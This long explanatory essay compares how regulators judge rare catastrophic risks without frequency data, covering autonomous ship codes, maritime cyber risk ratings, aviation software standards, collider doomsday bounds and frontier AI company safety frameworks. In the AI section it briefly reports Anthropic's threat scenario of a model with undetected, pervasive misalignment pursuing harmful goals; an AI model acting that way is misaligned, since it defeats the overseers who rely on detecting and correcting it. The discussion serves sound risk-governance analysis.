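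The code sets a relative standard, which IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes as the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. DNV had the same standard in mind for RBAT. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a 2023 draft for IMO's safety committee, proposed RBAT for the code's section on risk assessment.

The committee's next task, on its agenda for December 2026, is to plan an "experience-building phase". IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

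Those years will probably produce useful reports of faults and near misses, but too little sailing to measure the risk of a disaster. If 100 autonomous ships sailed from July 2026 until the start of 2032 without a serious accident, that would be 550 ship-years. By the rule of three, this record would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 180 per ship per year. Regulators will therefore still need something like RBAT when the code becomes mandatory.

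### Why past attacks are a poor guide

An attacker can disable several independent safeguards that would rarely fail together by chance. RBAT lists deliberate actions as one of its six kinds of cause, but Kvinnesland and colleagues leave the detailed analysis of hacking to separate cybersecurity schemes for the whole ship and its control centre.

Tam and Jones (2019) explain in *MaCRA*, their model for assessing maritime cyber risk, why attacks need to be treated differently from accidents. The risk of an accident depends on how likely it is to happen, whereas the risk of an attack depends on how easily someone can carry it out. For example, a navigation computer will rarely develop a chance fault that shifts the ship's apparent position by half a mile without setting off an alarm, but an attacker can try to cause that fault and wait until the ship is in a narrow channel at night.

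Ships also use standardised equipment, so an attack that works on one ship may work on hundreds of others with the same system. A year with few attacks is therefore little evidence that the next year will be similar.

Incident counts also have large gaps. Tam and Jones found general statistics hard to obtain because many small attacks go unnoticed and companies conceal some serious ones to avoid losing customers. Crews may also mistake an attack for human error or a broken machine. Analysts can correct accident records for under-reporting by comparing two databases, but this works badly for cyberattacks because an attack that nobody recognised will be missing from both.

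Even a complete count would mix very different events. In 2017 malware called NotPetya shut down computers at the shipping company Maersk and cost it up to $300 million, but its ships could still sail. A tally that includes this attack, a stolen password and a false GPS signal does not show how often hackers could run a ship aground. To turn the tally into a rate, analysts would also need to know how many ships were exposed and how many attempts failed.

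This record gives some support to the view that the threat to ships is exaggerated. Tam and Jones themselves wrote that most maritime cybercrime lacked the sophistication and scale of attacks on land. The harm is also usually financial. Kontovas and Chang (2025), in *Maritime Cybersecurity Risk Management*, note that attacks on ordinary information systems mainly cause economic losses, while attacks on the systems that control machinery can endanger the ship and its crew.

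The incident record is decent evidence that hackers have not often caused disasters at sea, since a sinking is hard to hide even if its cause can be hidden. It is much weaker evidence that hackers couldn't cause one, because capable attackers may have had no reason to sink a ship so far, and a war could quickly change that.

### Ease and reward

MaCRA replaces frequency with two ratings, and a third axis lists the ship's vulnerabilities and what could happen if somebody exploited them. The ratings are:

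- **Ease of exploit**, from tier 1, which requires the resources of a nation state, to tier 5, which requires little skill and ready-made tools.
- **Reward**, from tier 1 for an outcome of little or no value to the attacker, to tier 5 for one that the attacker and others want very much.

Jamming a ship's GPS so that it loses its position is easy and belongs in tier 5. Spoofing, in which the attacker sends a false position, takes more knowledge and might be in tier 3 or 4, depending on the ship's defences.

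The reward depends on who is attacking. Tam and Jones distinguish activists, competitors, criminals and terrorists, who want different things from the same ship. Assessors can also give the reward as a range. The ship's activity log may be worth little, but an attacker could use the computer that stores it to reach more valuable systems.

Suppose an assessor rates three attacks from the point of view of a cargo thief. The rewards here are invented:

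| Attack | Ease | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jam the GPS | 5 | 1 |
| Send a false position to lure the ship off course | 3 | 4 |
| Copy the cargo list from an unprotected computer | 5 | 4 |

The owner should protect the cargo list first, because no other attack in the table is easier or more rewarding. The other two attacks are harder to rank, because jamming is easier to carry out but spoofing offers a greater reward. Multiplying the tiers would give 5 for jamming and 12 for spoofing, but the tiers are only ranks, so a tier 4 reward is not necessarily worth four times as much as a tier 1 reward. The order could also change for a terrorist, who might value a grounding more than a cargo list.

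This approach lets assessors update a rating as soon as circumstances change, whereas an incident rate would change only after an attack had done damage. If somebody publishes a tool for spoofing GPS, or AI makes spoofing easier for beginners, assessors can raise the ease rating for that attack before any ship has suffered one.

The reward axis works less well when attacks hit unintended victims. NotPetya's creators were targeting Ukraine, so an assessor who asked what they would gain from attacking Maersk's container business would probably have rated the reward too low. Tam and Jones acknowledge that their model may be less accurate for accidental outcomes.

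Official guidance has moved away from simple frequencies too. Kontovas and Chang explain that IMO's security guidance defines risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and impact. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, keeps likelihood in its cyber guidelines but treats it as a combination of threat and vulnerability.

In 2024 IACS proposed a cyber method closer to traditional safety assessment, for use in the safety management systems that shipping companies already run. Kontovas, who earlier co-wrote a critique of Formal Safety Assessment, and Chang call the proposal promising. It makes sense to assess hacked steering and broken steering together, since either could run the ship aground. But they share only their consequences, and a traditional method still needs a likelihood for the hack.

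### Deciding without a yearly risk

RBAT and MaCRA help assessors find weak points and decide which to fix first, but assessors cannot use either method to show that a ship meets a risk limit such as 1 in 1,000 a year.

Suppose two autonomous ships have the same exposure, severity and safeguards, but one ship's steering software fails once a year and the other's once in 100 years. RBAT's standard ratings would be identical for both. If the fault is dangerous 10% of the time and each of two independent safeguards fails once in ten demands, the accident frequencies are

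1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 a year

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 a year.

A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would reject the first ship and approve the second.

RBAT still depends partly on probability. Its rule that each independent measure raises effectiveness by one level comes from an industrial safety standard whose levels are a factor of ten apart. Kvinnesland and colleagues also let assessors argue for a lower risk if they can show that a control system is unusually reliable, or return to an ordinary frequency matrix if the initial fault has nothing to do with software. These options are sensible, but for most software faults, assessors still rely on a general assumption about how often they occur.

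Without frequencies, assessors also cannot add the scenarios together to check whether a ship's many medium risks make an intolerable total.

Kvinnesland and colleagues interpret "reasonable" in the ALARP test as cost-effective and refer assessors to IMO's guidelines, but they cannot calculate IMO's cost per death averted without a frequency.

A break-even calculation partly solves this. Suppose a second obstacle detector costs $200,000 over a ship's 25-year life and could prevent a collision that kills ten people. At the $8.7 million per death that Germany and IACS proposed, preventing the collision is worth $87 million. The detector is therefore worth buying if it cuts the chance of the collision by at least

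$200,000 ÷ $87 million = 1 in 435 over the ship's life, or about 1 in 11,000 a year.

Assessors may be able to agree that the true reduction is well above or well below 1 in 11,000, even if they cannot estimate it precisely. For a busy harbour full of small boats, that figure might seem easy to exceed.

The calculation is less reliable for cyberattacks, because attackers respond to what the owner does. If the owner spends the $200,000 on protecting the steering, an attacker may switch to the engine controls, and the chance of a collision may hardly fall.

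## Aircraft software and particle colliders: claims of very small probability

Aviation regulators have kept the frequency axis that the designers of RBAT dropped. They require that a system failure that would kill several people, and usually destroy the airliner, be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure for some hardware, but nobody can demonstrate it for software by testing. Physicists dealt with similarly small probabilities when people asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

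### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit goes back to the certification of Concorde, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, recounts in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Checking every hazard against a combined limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

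1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The figure of 100 failure conditions was a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each just met the limit, their total probability would be ten times what the officials intended.

The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe, but doesn't treat it as sufficient. It also generally requires that no single failure, however improbable, be able to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore meet the figure by designing systems in which a catastrophe takes more than one failure. If a main part fails once in a million hours, and its backup is broken without anyone knowing at most a thousandth of the time, both will be out of action at most once in a billion hours, provided that the two failures are independent. Engineers can measure a failure rate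 of one in a million hours.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. It also exempts some evacuation equipment from probability calculations, because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. For that equipment, it asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

A limit of one in a billion seems less strict for a fleet than for a single flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

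### Testing for a thousand years

By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to support the limit with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them. At NASA, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If the software just met that target, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and they thought few test programmes could afford more than ten copies.

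Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to test whether the trend in failures as programmers fix bugs could predict how reliable a program will become. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because bugs that rarely cause failures are rarely found. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

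Running tests faster than real time helps when a system acts infrequently. Software that makes one decision a month could meet the same target after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so one machine can't test it much faster than real time. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator resembles real flight and whether the program that checks the results can detect a wrong one.

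Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed in 1993, reliability improved much less than it would have if failures were independent, partly because a situation that one team gets wrong is likely to be hard for the other too.

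### An even chance of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a clean test gives in future flights. Let the software fail at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). An assessor who starts with no idea of λ, and treats every value as equally plausible, will give λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀) after t₀ hours without a failure. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

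P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of survival is 1/2. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should give the software a 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion hours.

A real assessor knows something about the software before testing it. The simplest version of the model counts that knowledge as b extra hours of failure-free running, so after t₀ hours of failure-free tests, the chance of surviving another t hours is (b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t). For an even chance of surviving a billion hours after 1,000 hours of tests, b would have to be 999,999,000. Practically all the confidence would come from what the assessor believed beforehand. Even if the model's details are open to objection, a different starting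 assumption would have to be extremely optimistic to close the millionfold gap between 1,000 hours and a billion.

### DO-178C: more severe failures, more checking

Aviation regulators do not ask for a software failure rate. They accept a standard called DO-178C, under which the severity of a possible failure determines how thoroughly developers must plan, check and document the software:

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
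| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic: several deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: distress, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

The frequency limits apply to the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C adds levels and objectives for their software. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level. For instance, developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

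Testing also becomes more demanding. For example, code might open an engine's thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. At level C, tests must run every line. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of the decision, and two tests on the ground would be enough, one with reverse thrust selected and one without. Neither would check that the reversers stay shut in the air. At level A, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the developer must also test the software with reverse thrust selected in flight.

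This is a sensible way to find mistakes. But level A's frequency limit is 100 times stricter than level B's, and nobody has shown that the additional work makes failures 100 times rarer. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, though more of its objectives require an independent checker. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that regulators required a tiny probability, conceded that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepted weaker evidence. In 2011 they added that the industry still collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

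Defenders reply that there is nothing better to require. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, from a company that sells software-testing tools, explains that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Airliners have also for decades relied on software to fly, and coding errors have caused few crashes. That record is good evidence for the safety of those aircraft but weaker evidence for the safety of a new design.

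The level also depends on a correct severity rating. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its specification required, and Boeing had rated this kind of failure as less than catastrophic. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements this.

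The ALARP test is also hard to apply without a failure rate, because a manufacturer cannot calculate the benefit of another safeguard. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure the reliability of some software, and that those who only follow a standard in such cases may miss ways to reduce risk. Ashmore acknowledges that measurement will not be practical for every system.

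Designers can avoid some of the problem by relying less on software. Under draft British nuclear guidelines from 1991, assessors were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection would have to add a separate safety system. Relying less on software is harder for an aircraft that cannot fly without its computers.

### Betting that the software is perfect

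Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article suggests that evidence of careful development is better used to judge the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all, because reviews and proofs are meant to remove every fault. They don't help an assessor distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this idea. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. Let p₀ be the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability q on each flight. After n clean flights, the chance of completing m more is

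(p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) ÷ (p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ).

The assessor uses the value of q that makes the answer smallest, rather than guessing q. A very high q would almost certainly have caused a failure during the tests, and a very low one would be unlikely to cause a failure later, so the worst value is in between. With p₀ at 90%, the chance of an equally long clean run is at least 97%, compared with 50% for the assessor who knew nothing. The chance is at least 93% for a run ten times as long, and at least 90% for a run of any length.

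Being 90% confident that software is free of faults is a weaker assurance than a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, even though that rate amounts to about a 10% chance of failure over the life of a fleet. If the software does have a fault, it might fail far more often than once in the fleet's life, and several aircraft could crash before anyone understood why.

The 90% also needs support. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) adds evidence from earlier systems that came from the same process and have run for a long time without failing. Littlewood and Strigini had calculated in their 1993 article how much confidence such a record can justify. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. But the assessor would have to know that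 all eight programs were fault-free, not just that none has failed yet, and that the ninth project resembles them.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022) derived bounds that allow for doubt about whether test results are independent, and applied them to a nuclear plant's protection system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, acknowledges that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. The method's main benefit is that it stops assessors from introducing unjustified optimism through a convenient starting assumption.

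Operators can also limit the damage from a wrong estimate by starting with a few aircraft and grounding them after the first serious failure. This is not possible when the first failure would destroy the world.

### Cosmic rays and the Brookhaven collider

In 1999 some newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, could destroy the Earth. It was about to collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Reviewers worried most about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If a negatively charged strangelet could form and survive, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

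Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and they also had a kind of accident record. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets should have consumed the Moon long ago.

This argument is weaker because the two kinds of collision could leave strangelets moving at different speeds. A strangelet that a cosmic ray knocks out of the Moon's surface moves very fast and might break up before it can grow, whereas head-on collisions in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Two groups of physicists therefore calculated bounds under various assumptions. Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the risk for Brookhaven, relied on the Moon's survival. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered cosmic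 rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would eventually enter stars and blow them up, so astronomers' counts of exploding stars limit how often such collisions could produce strangelets.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, converted their results into bounds for RHIC's planned ten years, and multiplied some of them by a world population of 6 billion. The table does this for all five:

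| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, more cautious | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, fast destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

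These are upper limits, and the real risk may well be zero. They are also not very demanding. As Kent notes, Busza and colleagues' figures correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

### How small is small enough?

Kent's main objection is that the reviewers declared the risk acceptable without saying what would make it so. In the first version of their report, Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 in a billion per year allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed their reassurances, said they would not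 try to decide what risk was acceptable, and put more weight on the theoretical arguments. According to Kent, the American government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven did not ask for approval again after the revision.

Kent argues that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a bound that allows 120 expected deaths cannot be reassuring by itself. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths it would cause is standard in risk analysis, although the leader of CERN's panel called Kent's use of it absurd. People who give large disasters extra weight would want an even lower bound.

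To find a stricter standard, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of killing about five people below one in a million a year. The same ratio of risk to deaths gives a limit for killing everyone of

1/1,000,000 × 5 ÷ 6 billion, or about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

If future generations count too, the limit could be ten million times lower. HSE's criterion is an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, and extending it in the same way would give a limit of about 1 in 600 billion a year. HSE never intended its criterion for the end of the world, but even this looser limit is about 1,200 times stricter than Dar and colleagues' main bound.

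Kent takes several counterarguments seriously, including that the experiment had benefits and that limits this low might rule out a great deal of science. Some officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an existing danger does not normally justify exposing people to a new, avoidable one. This seems right to me as a point about consent, but it leaves open who should choose the limit.

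Kent wanted society to agree on limits in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. The American judge Richard Posner went further and proposed a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival, as *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts.

### Compton's three in a million

At least one person apparently did set a limit in advance. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might start a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

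Nobody knows how Compton got this number. Kent found no such probability in the Los Alamos analysis, and no results from which anyone could derive one. The analysis argued on physical grounds that the reaction could not sustain itself. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up, and that it was far too large. But Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct the interview.

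The number is therefore poor evidence about the risk from the first bomb test, but it is some evidence of what risk Compton thought tolerable in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these bounds depend on the reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add:

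P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) = P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Doing the same with the second term gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X|A). Take a report that puts the risk at one in a billion, and suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

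P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change it. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A figure that small is little more than an expression of confidence in the argument.

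Even if an error is as likely to make the report's estimate too high as too low, a risk estimated at one in a billion can be lower than that by at most one in a billion, but it could be much higher.

### Choosing the two unknowns

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would deserve retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the share of flawed papers is probably higher, though physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

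A more careful approach is to assess separately whether the theory, the model that applies it and the calculations are correct. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Small chances of error also add up. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

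In 2005, when RHIC had already run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be here to discuss colliders if the Earth had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still obtained a risk below one in a trillion a year. The case supports assigning a fairly high probability to a flaw in such arguments, but it also shows that a flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion.

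The probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to estimate. One way is to estimate the probability of each condition the disaster would require. According to Kent, strange matter must be stable, negatively charged strangelets must be able to exist, and the collider must be able to make them. If all three were true, the remaining steps to disaster would be plausible. If each condition has a 1 in 10 chance and the three are independent, their combined probability is 1 in 1,000, the figure used in the example. At 1 in 100 each, the combined probability is one in a million, and the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Both sets of odds are guesses, and a mistake in basic theory could affect all three conditions at once.

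Ord and colleagues instead work backwards from a limit. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. Their critics could fairly answer that most flaws in a physics paper do not raise the chance of catastrophe to anywhere near 0.15%.

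More arguments can reduce the second term, as long as they don't share a weakness. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes at the LHC would be harmless. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that became trapped in the Earth without harming it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million, but only if their failures were independent. A shared assumption could make all three fail, just as losing a shared power supply can stop several reactor pumps.

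Ord and colleagues argue that the correction does not forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless, but without a plausible mechanism for disaster, they reason, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. They also apply the correction to their own method. If there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

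Their method matters most for claims of tiny probabilities. If an analyst puts a risk at 5%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can raise it by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that published probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the correction would hardly change them. The correction would matter a great deal if an AI developer claimed a risk of 1 in 10 billion. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) compares limits across industries and gives the same figure as one that AI companies should not reach through clever arguments.

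## AI company frameworks: capability thresholds in place of risk levels

A company about to release a frontier AI model does not know how many people will try to misuse it or how often they will succeed, but it can test what the model can do. The largest developers have therefore built their safety frameworks around capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards or stop a release. A capability threshold is a proxy for a level of risk, much as the NRC used reactor core damage as a proxy for harm to the public.

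*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the frameworks share. For example, developers intend to test models in a way that brings out their full ability, and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

### From a threat scenario to a release decision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill. Meta's staff and outside experts then write a threat scenario in which a small group learns enough science to carry out complex laboratory work. They also list the capabilities a model would need to make this possible, including graduate-level knowledge of biology and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts.

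Next, Meta tests the model before adding safeguards, with the tools it would have in the planned release. Some tests are automated. In others, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or researchers measure how much it improves people's performance on a task. Meta treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because users may later find better prompts and tools. OpenAI's assumption seems safer, since users may have years to find what testers miss in a few weeks.

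If the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, Meta has to add safeguards and check that they work. Staff then judge the residual risk, usually by going through the scenario again with the safeguards in place. Finally, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

Nobody has to estimate a frequency at any point, which is also true of DO-178C, the aircraft software standard.

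### Thresholds at four companies

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times, and the current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and EU rules, and uses its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, for its own approach to the most serious risks. Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

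| Company | Example of a threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who decides | Severity stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, monitoring, protection against theft | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | For novel weapons, harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
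| OpenAI | "High": the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case before outside release, tighter security | Corporate governance bodies | No figure |
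| Meta | "High": release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No figure |

OpenAI and Meta also have a higher level, "Critical", at which safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI reserves it for models that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Meta's definition includes new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release and whose likelihood or severity it cannot adequately "characterize or bound with current methods". Meta's rule is sensible for risks without data because it requires the developer to act when the risk cannot be estimated.

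However, Meta says it will prevent theft and tampering with a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording resembles ALARP, but under ALARP an operator cannot refuse a measure just because the operator can't afford it, and Meta doesn't say how it would weigh cost against risk.

Company executives make the final decision in nearly every case. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a further safety review when a model moves from research to internal use, and another when it moves to release. The document also mentions new safety cases, which are closer to what a nuclear or railway operator would have to produce. These companies mostly review their own safety cases, however, whereas a nuclear operator submits its case to a regulator.

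### Severity without likelihood

OpenAI's figure of more than 50 deaths is almost the same as HSE's criterion for a major industrial accident, but only HSE also sets a maximum frequency. OpenAI says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it judges residual risk, and will not release a model if that risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't put a number on those levels. None of the other three companies states a maximum acceptable probability either.

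Anthropic does express likelihood in words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, one threat is that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, meaning that it pursues harmful goals in most situations. Anthropic argues that this is "very unlikely", and that if it happened, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose these phrases mean 1% and 60%. The chance of unmitigated harm is then at most

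1% × 40% = 0.4%.

If they mean 5% and 55%, it is at most 5% × 45%, or about 2.3%, almost six times as much. Both readings are reasonable, so a reader cannot compare Anthropic's conclusion with a numerical limit. The wording is still useful because it shows which parts of the argument Anthropic thinks are weakest, and a critic can attack them separately.

### How Anthropic met its research threshold

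One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation.

The second condition sounds simple but took several attempts to define. Suppose developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, which together is a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so the gain would have to be

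9 × 9 = 81-fold.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argued that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened next. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which had seen an unredacted copy, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed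 from current models.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because a measured trend shows acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on the forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't identify the models Anthropic has in mind.

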